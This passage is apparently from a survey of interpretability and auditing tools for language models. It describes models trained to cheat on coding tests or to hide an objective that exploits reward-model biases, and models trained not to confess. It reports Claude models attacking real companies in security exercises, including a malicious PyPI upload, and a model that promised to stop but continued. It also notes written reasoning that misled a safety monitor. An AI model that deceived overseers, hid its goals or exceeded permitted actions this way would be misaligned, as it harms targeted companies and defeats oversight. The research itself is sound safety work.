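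The researchers used 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test the code had to pass. They made each response begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared among the top ten J-lens words at that token. They found essentially none in the baseline and many in the other three versions, even when the user asked for something as harmless as a credit card number checker. On prompts unrelated to coding, the words didn't appear in any version.

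The signal was already strong after the first stage, before reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for cheating, so the words may show only that the model had read a great deal about cheating. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, so it does follow the behaviour to some extent. But the researchers knew what flaw to look for when they chose their list of words. An auditor who got the same readings from an unfamiliar model would have a good reason to investigate its code, but would still have to catch it cheating.

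Researchers have tested several generations of auditing tools on another of these models, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 from a 2025 study by Sam Marks and colleagues. Its training began with synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models (the systems that score a language model's answers during training), such as favoring recipes with chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

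Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams, which had different kinds of access and didn't know what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective. This showed that a blind audit could uncover a hidden objective. But there were only four teams, and they differed in both members and access, so the exercise couldn't show how much any one tool had contributed. The same people also can't repeat it, because they now know the answer.

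A later study by Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one that was not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data. If so, an auditor with the data could search it directly.

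The J-lens needs no such documents. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the model at the start of its responses to three kinds of prompt. Some were neutral, such as "What is 17 times 23?", some touched on one of the biases, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, and the rest asked the model about itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words on all three kinds. Neither word appeared in a version without the hidden objective, or when the logit lens was applied to the flawed model. Since the words appeared even on a multiplication problem, an auditor wouldn't have to guess which topics would set off the behaviour. But they appeared among ordinary words such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and someone who didn't know the answer could easily have missed them.

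Training on a narrow subject may also leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who found that simple interpretability methods could reveal the content of such training in some models. A motive that emerged gradually from many kinds of training might be much harder to detect. Both models with planted flaws described here were trained on documents written to plant them, so results on these models can't fully show whether the methods would detect such a motive.

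### An automated auditor with an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a stricter test on the model from the Marks study. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that didn't include the Oxford documents. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model using various combinations of tools. To pass, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models, not just find individual habits such as adding chocolate to recipes.

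According to Anthropic, agents without the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found explanations that described this as an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE revealed some individual biases but not what they had in common.

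The NLA added something the other tools had missed, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers had chosen a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs. Because the NLA was a copy of the flawed model, it started with some knowledge of the Oxford documents. That would be normal in a real audit, but it means the answer may have come partly from the NLA's own weights.

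Access to the training data reduced the NLA's advantage. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. The NLA then gave them no benefit and was almost a distraction. When they could search the data from every stage, they did worse because they assumed the fault lay in the later stages and looked mainly there, and in this case the NLA helped. A developer with good search tools may therefore need an NLA most when it does not know where in its data to look.

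### When black-box tools do better

Results from a single model may reflect that model more than the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or criticising AI regulation. Half learned the behaviour from documents that described it and half from example conversations. The researchers also trained all 56 not to confess, half with a mild method and half with a stronger one.

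An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The researchers then gave the investigator one extra tool at a time and repeated the investigation 16 times for each model and tool.

Three black-box tools helped most. One is prefilling, where the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The other two have the model write the user's next message or continue plain text outside the chat format. None helped when the investigator had to think of its own inputs. When a second AI model generated a wide variety of inputs, success rose to 52% with prefilling, 53% with user messages and 58% with plain text.

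The five tools that used the models' internals did less well. They were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering, which changes activations to push a model towards honesty or confession. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40% to 47%, while plain-text continuation reached 87%. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse on average with the internal tools than with chat alone. Honesty steering was harmful overall because it often led models to admit to faults they didn't have.

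Internal readings did help with some behaviours. Audits of one model that criticised AI regulation succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 14 with activation oracles, but prefilling with generated inputs succeeded in 15. None of the internal tools helped to find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the model wrote the user's messages itself, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

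The investigator was part of the problem. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, a useful clue, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might make better use of such evidence. *AuditBench* appeared in February 2026, before the J-lens and Anthropic's NLAs, so its results give little indication of how those tools would compare.

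*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with three kinds of secret-keeping model. Two hid a word or an instruction, like the models in the activation oracle tests, and the third gave advice based on the user's gender while denying that it knew it. A small language model was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret. The logit lens and SAEs consistently improved its guesses, but prefilling the secret-keeping model's reply, for example with "My secret is:", worked better. For two of the models, the researchers had mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated training text to avoid making the internal tools look unrealistically good.

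In both studies, the models had learned to keep secrets while answering as an assistant. Making them write the user's messages, or starting their answers for them, may just have taken them outside the situations where that training applied. A model that concealed something more thoroughly might resist these methods. No tool of either kind improved on chat by more than about two percentage points on the hardest models in *AuditBench*, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession.

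These are still the fairest comparisons available, and they don't support a general preference for internal readings for finding out whether a problem is present. An auditor should probably try varied black-box prompts first. But Cywiński and colleagues point out that some of these methods, such as having a model complete a user's message, go beyond standard access, so an outside auditor may still have to ask the developer for that access. *AuditBench* also counts a run as a success if any one of ten guesses is right, so a successful run can include nine false leads that somebody would have to investigate in a real audit.

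### Why Claude attacked real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real companies during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In its written reasoning, Claude often called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed this.

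By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. In a longer assessment, which also disclosed a fourth incident, it says it should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos used a password or key that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

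Anthropic first checked whether Mythos could recognise the evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed each piece, out of context, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos had clearly described only 1% of them that way.

The researchers then returned to the point where Mythos was about to commit to its plan, changed the evidence available to it and let it continue. Signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When a line of output stated outright that the target was on the public internet, Mythos stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

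This is good evidence against Anthropic's first explanation. If Mythos had acted only because it thought the targets were simulated, it should have shown more restraint when it said they might be real. The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission to attack. A record showing that the company had existed for years made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of runs in which Opus engaged with the target from 69% to 23%, and a clear prohibition in the user's message cut it to zero. Making targets look more real might therefore do little to restrain either model, while clearer limits on permission would help with Opus.

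All of this was possible without reading activations, but it required the original models, their full transcripts and the ability to restart the models at a chosen point. METR's investigators didn't have that access for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic also used readings to look for doubts that Mythos hadn't written down. The template lens found words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often where Mythos called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text). Of 234 actions where the written reasoning referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had NLA explanations suggesting that something was real. In one, Mythos wrote about a simulated payment page while the explanation described a real one.

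NLA explanations fairly often contain false claims, and "real" might mean only that the page worked. The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often such explanations appear when the environment actually is a simulation. In answers to follow-up questions, 4% of explanations repeatedly described Mythos as building a justification for carrying on. But Mythos was writing an argument for carrying on, so these explanations may only have summarised the text.

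Anthropic made a better comparison with the internal research model from another of the incidents. When asked what it would do if it knew its target was real, the model said in 210 responses that it would stop, but then continued the task. The NLA showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of these responses, and no reliable sign in those where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The value of this comparison depends on the number of responses in the second group, because a signal that appears 5% of the time would be missing from a set of 30 about a quarter of the time.

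Anthropic calls the readings of Mythos inconclusive on their own. Its researchers say they trust written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. This preference is surprising because Mythos's written reasoning had helped to mislead the company in July. It also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model that checks transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

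The company's tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. None of them included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Better readings of the transcripts from those tests might have given a warning, but they could not have shown what Mythos's activations would be in a situation nobody had tested.

Anthropic also searched Mythos's training for the cause of its biased reasoning. It found no single cause, but it did find that it had left out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. A version trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake that probably made Mythos worse. The useful evidence here came from training a second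 version and comparing how the two behaved, whereas in the case of the unexpected Russian, NLA explanations had led researchers to the faulty training data.

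## The view that only fuller understanding, or models built to be readable, will do

Anthropic had full access to Mythos 5 but found no single cause for the model's biased reasoning. Some researchers expect audits to keep ending this way as long as people can read what a model represents but not how it uses those representations to reach a decision. They want to work out that procedure, or to build models whose procedures people can follow.

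### From concepts to procedures

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose a reading of its middle layers contains "Texas", "capital" and "Austin". Those words are consistent with two explanations. The model may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, a procedure that would work for any city whose state it knows. Or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, with "Texas" present only because the word often appears near both. In that case, the procedure would work only for pairs the model has memorised.

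An auditor who wants to predict a model's behaviour in new conditions needs to know which procedure it uses. Elhage and colleagues gave this as a reason for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's detailed computations. They compared it to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. If it worked, people might be able to explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future models. Auditors could still miss faults, as programmers miss bugs in source code they can read in full, but they could search the whole model for a fault instead of waiting for a test to trigger it.

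### Tracing a circuit

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for recovering part of the procedure a model uses to produce an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first step is to train a more readable substitute for the model's MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a few features. A transcoder also uses a few features, but it takes what goes into an MLP block and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for a step of the computation. If x_ℓ is the residual stream entering the MLP in layer ℓ, the strengths of that layer's features are

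f_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero. The features of a layer can contribute to the MLP output in that layer and in every later one, so the predicted output of layer ℓ is

m̂_ℓ = D₁→ℓ f₁ + D₂→ℓ f₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ f_ℓ

Each D is a matrix that turns feature strengths into a contribution to the stream. Training brings the predicted outputs close to the real ones in all layers and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

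In the second step, the researchers run the original model on a single prompt, record its attention weights and the amount each normalisation divided by, and hold those values fixed in the substitute. They also add back whatever the transcoder failed to predict, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The patched substitute then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and the direct influence of one feature on another is the strength of the first feature times a fixed weight.

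Suppose that "Texas" has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a feature that makes the model say "Austin", so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If "say a capital" contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, "Dallas" directly contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the error nodes contribute 0.2, the total is 4. Half of the push towards "Austin" comes through "Texas", and 15% comes directly from "Dallas".

Repeating this for every pair of active features gives the attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program keeps only those that matter most to the output. With the usual settings, this removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. A researcher then groups related features by hand.

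The graph for the Dallas prompt contained both procedures. One path ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut ran directly from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", as expected from the graph. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt, Haiku's output was "Sacramento".

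A graph can also explain what a lens only detects. The J-lens found "reward" and "bias" in a model with a hidden objective even when the prompt was a multiplication problem. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier traced features for reward-model biases in a model with the same kind of objective, and found that these features took direct input from features for the chat format. Training had apparently tied the objective to the assistant's role, which would explain why the topic made no difference.

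### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

When given 36 + 59, Haiku outputs 95. The graph shows two parallel paths. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and produces an estimate near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph contained no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and separately learned to do addition, so nothing required the two to match.

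This is good evidence against trusting a model's account of a decision it made in one step. It has less bearing on reasoning written before an answer, because the model can use that reasoning to reach the answer, whereas Haiku explained itself after giving the sum.

The same last-digit feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped Haiku predict the year 1995. That year is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. An auditor who had only the feature's label, about adding 6 and 9, would probably have dismissed its activity in a bibliography as noise. Knowing what the feature does made it possible to predict the effect of an edit even in a citation.

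### How often tracing works, and how much it captures

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the substitute more directly on a small model with 18 layers. When the model ran with its MLP blocks replaced and no error nodes to correct it, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. A method used to support claims about an unfamiliar model would need to do much better.

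The substitute can also match the original's output without computing it in the same way. To check, the researchers made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The differences then grew with each layer. A graph is therefore more reliable for one step than for a long chain of steps.

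Because the method holds attention fixed, it doesn't explain why the model attended to some parts of the text and not others. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that responds to text after "(B)" but left out the key step, how the model recognised 1945 as correct. In another case, Haiku refused a request, written with garbled spelling, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Safety auditors are likely to meet such prompts often, because people who want to misuse a model disguise their requests.

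Tracing also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. That is fast for research, but each graph explains the choice of only one token, and an agent's transcript can contain millions.

These papers partly support the ambitious view by showing that the procedure a model uses can differ from both the model's own explanation and a reader's first guess, and that people can sometimes recover the actual procedure. They don't show that anyone can recover enough procedures to audit a whole model, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety.

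### Amodei's deadline and Cammarata's neurons

In an April 2025 essay quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called people's lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Amodei also set a goal for the company that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Meeting that goal would not require full reverse engineering, since a tool can detect a fault without explaining everything around it. It would still help auditors a great deal, because finding no problems with such a tool would be some evidence that a model was sound.

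The most optimistic recent case for full understanding came from Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire. A neuron here is a unit inside an MLP block. Researchers had mostly given up on reading neurons one by one because many seemed to do several unrelated jobs. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If that was right, researchers would have to untangle the network with a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder before they could read it.

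In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, 99–100% of them were, with the same network size and training data. This suggests that the neurons were hard to interpret because the deep layers were poorly trained, rather than because there were too few neurons. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. In larger networks, the general car neuron divided into neurons for many kinds of car.

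Cammarata's team made preliminary estimates for Alibaba's open-weight language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs, or "poles", separately. About 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many apparent second functions had developed from the first. For example, one neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

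Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak responses count. They also seem to conflict with the results of Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoder features beat raw neurons on all their measures, although they too thought that neurons could give useful insights. The two studies used different models and ways of describing neurons. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), adds evidence that does not depend on judging what a neuron means. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. If so few activations matter at any moment, a person or a program has far fewer to explain.

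Other researchers were less impressed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because Cammarata's figures describe neurons one at a time, while an auditor needs to know what they do together.

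If Cammarata is right, though, researchers could trace influences between the model's own neurons. Circuit tracing relies on a substitute model that may not work in the same way as the original, and its error nodes hide part of the computation.

### Models built to be readable

Developers could also train models to be readable from the start, which would avoid much of the untangling. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in November 2025 by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a person to follow.

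One of their tasks was to close a piece of text in Python code with the right quotation mark, single or double. The part of the model that did this was small enough to describe in full. One neuron detected that a quotation mark had appeared, and another recorded which kind it was. Attention used the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. A person who knows this can work out when the model will fail, for example if something draws its attention away from the opening mark. Supporters of full understanding hope for this kind of prediction about new conditions.

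Across several such tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction loss. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Sparser weights made models more readable but less capable. Larger models improved that trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and gpt-oss-120b has over a thousand times as many.

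Guide Labs, a start-up, gave up some readability to build a much larger model. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights and sends its predictions through a layer of concepts. Its developers chose and named about 33,000 of these in advance. The model discovers about 100,000 more during training, and a remainder has no label. For any word the model writes, a user can see which concepts contributed. The company put its capability at about 90% of that of existing models. That is a modest loss compared with OpenAI's, but less of the model is readable, because the layers that calculate the concepts are still a large neural network that nobody designed. An auditor would know that a concept such as "fraud" had contributed to an answer but might not know why it was active.

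Neither project had produced a readable model that could compete with the best ordinary ones. A developer that used one for its main product would have to give up capability or pay far more for it, and might well lose customers to a competitor using an ordinary model.

### Why two leading teams changed direction

Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that their team had turned away from full reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they say they were disappointed by progress in their own work and in other people's. The errors that sparse autoencoders and similar tools leave behind show no sign of disappearing. When researchers remove one component of a model, others may take over its function, so an important component can look unimportant. A model that uses tools over many turns also follows a much more complicated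 procedure than one that completes a sentence about Dallas. The team saw no sign that readable models would become cheap enough for frontier use, although they wrote this before Guide Labs released Steerling-8B.

The team spent much of 2024 improving how closely sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations, without knowing how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let anyone do. They now want researchers to choose a task with a checkable result, try simple methods first, and judge ambitious work by the same standard.

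Their main example is another experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's representation of being tested. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The team could show that a problem was present even though it understood very little of what else was happening in the model.

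Nanda went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead and describing no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. Nanda and colleagues are more careful in writing, where they call reverse engineering one bet among several and do not ask everyone to stop working on it.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully, but over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that models don't mention in writing and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

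Lindsey emphasises urgency more than disappointment. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators also need to explain incidents that have already happened. Full understanding may still be possible, but the team with perhaps the strongest record in pursuing it no longer expects to wait for it, less than a month before the year in Amodei's goal begins.

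The change worries people who still want a science of how models work. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that nobody could have predicted the practical uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that much of AI safety research seems to have given up on deep understanding. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that once researchers judge every tool by whether it beats black-box methods on a task, they keep the tools that score well, whether or not those tools explain anything. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which can invent what it describes and doesn't show which part of an activation led to which sentence.

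That complaint has some merit, but the tests that Nanda and colleagues propose include tests of understanding. One is to find a model's hidden goal without knowing it in advance, and another is to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a deception. A researcher who understands a model should do well on both. If years of ambitious work helped with neither, it would be hard to say what the work had explained.

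### Whether AI could do the work

Both teams changed direction partly because people's time is limited. Defenders of full understanding can answer that people no longer have to do most of the work. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons. At two poles per neuron, that makes about 3.3 million poles. At an hour per pole, a researcher working 2,000 hours a year would need about 1,600 years. A few thousand AI agents working around the clock at the same speed could finish in weeks.

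Cammarata proposes experiments "at agentic scale" with this in mind. Tigges and colleagues use AI agents to write descriptions of neurons, then check whether each description predicts when its neuron will respond. This helps with a weakness of the plan, that an agent can write a plausible description of anything. A false description should fail to predict the neuron's responses to new text, and a person can check the score without studying the neuron.

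Describing each neuron is easier than explaining the connections between them. With 1.6 million neurons, there are about 1.3 trillion possible pairs. Most pairs surely don't matter, but someone has to find out which do, and when. Ameisen and colleagues could follow connections that hold across many prompts for small sums, but found most others hard to understand. Automation may make connections easier to examine without making them simpler to explain.

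Ameisen and colleagues also mention in passing that it may one day be enough for an AI to understand a model's features. That might satisfy a developer if the AI's explanations led to repairs that worked. An outside auditor would have to trust the AI giving the explanations, and METR's investigators could not fully trust their own AI analysts.

A blind audit would be a fair test of whether this approach adds anything. Researchers could give AI agents a full set of neuron descriptions for a model with a planted flaw and compare their success rate with the 12–15% that Anthropic's agents achieved with a natural language autoencoder.

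## Whether a reading says what the model is computing

A blind audit measures how often a tool helps investigators, but an auditor must also interpret individual readings. Suppose an AI agent is filling in an expense form, and a tool outputs "fraud" for one of its middle-layer activations. The model may have classified the expenses as fraudulent. The activation may instead represent only the word, because the form has a warning about fraud at the bottom, or "fraud" may have come from the tool rather than the activation. Even if the reading is right, what it describes may not affect what the agent does next.

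The weakest test of a reading is whether it sounds plausible. Stronger tests, in increasing order, are whether it predicts the model's behaviour, whether an independent method agrees with it, and whether changing the activation changes the behaviour. The most demanding test is whether the tool can find a fact that someone planted in the model.

### Explanations that sound right

Statements from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can be plausible but false. Many are about the text the model has read, so anyone can check them. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an Anthropic NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge many statements that the NLA for Opus 4.6 made about what the model had read. According to the follow-up study *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, about 64% of the NLA's statements about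 themes were true, compared with 28% of those that named a person or other entity and 24% of those about details such as quotations.

The false statements were usually related to the text, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true. "Fraud" is closer to a theme than to a detail, so an auditor could give it some weight if it kept appearing. But all these checks use statements about the text, which can be verified by reading it, and there is no similar way to verify whether a model was planning to mislead its grader.

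The follow-up study tested whether training would correct an NLA that started out with false explanations. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the researchers replaced Claude's usual starting summaries with statements meant to be entirely false. After reinforcement learning, this NLA explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for an NLA with the normal start, yet 99.3% of its statements about the text were false. Even the normal NLA's share of true statements fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% to 7.6%.

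One likely reason is that an NLA can reconstruct an activation fairly well from very little information. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to lie. The final paragraph of Claude's ordinary explanations describes that word, and an NLA started from only those paragraphs explained 67% of the variance.

Training did remove some errors. When every starting explanation ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", the NLA stopped producing the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. The sentence took up limited space and gave the reconstructor no information about the activation. A false statement that varies with the text is harder to remove, because the reconstructor may learn to use it.

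These researchers used a small model and only a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's standard setup for that model. The explanations from the NLA for Opus 4.6 were much more accurate, even though it explained only about 61% of the variance. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that the word "fraud" in an explanation is correct.

### Controls with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity that appeared to be related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for making many comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. One probe, trained on activations from a randomised version of BERT, an older language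 model, had some success at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also produce convincing features from random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised copies of them. They tested 100 features from each SAE in the usual way, by checking whether a feature's label predicts where the feature is active. On the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals.

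A random network can't recognise fraud, but it still turns the word "fraud" into similar numbers each time. An SAE can learn a feature for those numbers, and a labeller can describe that feature correctly. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers, the scores fell almost to chance. In the expense example, a "fraud" feature with an excellent score might therefore detect only the word on the form.

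Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but in the random copies they still responded to only one or a few. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik et al. trained SAEs to make both the features and the computation between them sparse, and found that the computation was sparser in trained language models than in randomised ones.

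SAEs can therefore detect some of what a model has learned, but an auditor still has to check the feature in question. For a fraud feature, the auditor can test whether it activates on descriptions of fraud that never use the word "fraud" and stays inactive when the word appears in an innocent context.

A model with random weights is also an easy baseline to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of small networks that solve physics equations, compared each network with untrained ones and with ones trained on other equations. It counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of results from those comparison networks. For a suspected fault in a language model, the equivalent comparison would be with a similar model that lacks the fault. Gurnee and colleagues were able to make this comparison, and found "reward" and "bias" in a model with a hidden objective but not in a version without it.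 An auditor of a released model would usually have only an earlier version for comparison, and that version might have the same fault.

### Whether a reading adds anything to the text

A reading of "fraud" would deserve more trust if it usually appeared before the agent invented an expense and rarely before it entered a real one. But the prompt alone might make an invented expense predictable, for example by telling the agent to reach a certain total regardless of the receipts. A tool that only repeated information from the prompt would then predict the agent's behaviour well without revealing anything about its reasoning.

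Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They studied Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning (LIT), two methods older than NLAs. In both, one language model answers questions about another's activations. The questions, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the text, came from tests that earlier researchers had used to show that these kinds of methods work. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT averaged 64% correct and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also averaged 64% when given only the text and the question. On Ministral 8B, the text-only version averaged higher than either method.

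The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from LIT's input activations. A language model that saw only the reconstructed text did about as well as LIT on most of the questions. LIT could therefore have succeeded by recovering the text and answering from it, without using any information the target model had added.

An auditor already has the text, so a useful reading must reveal something a capable reader would miss. The NLA explanations of Claude's unexpected Russian replies probably meet this standard, because they led researchers to faulty training data. A reading of "fraud" over an obviously forged receipt fails it, because the auditor can already see the forgery. Li and colleagues suggest a more general test, using inputs that the describing model and the target model would answer differently. If the describing model changes its answer when it receives the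 target's activations, it is probably using them.

### When two methods agree

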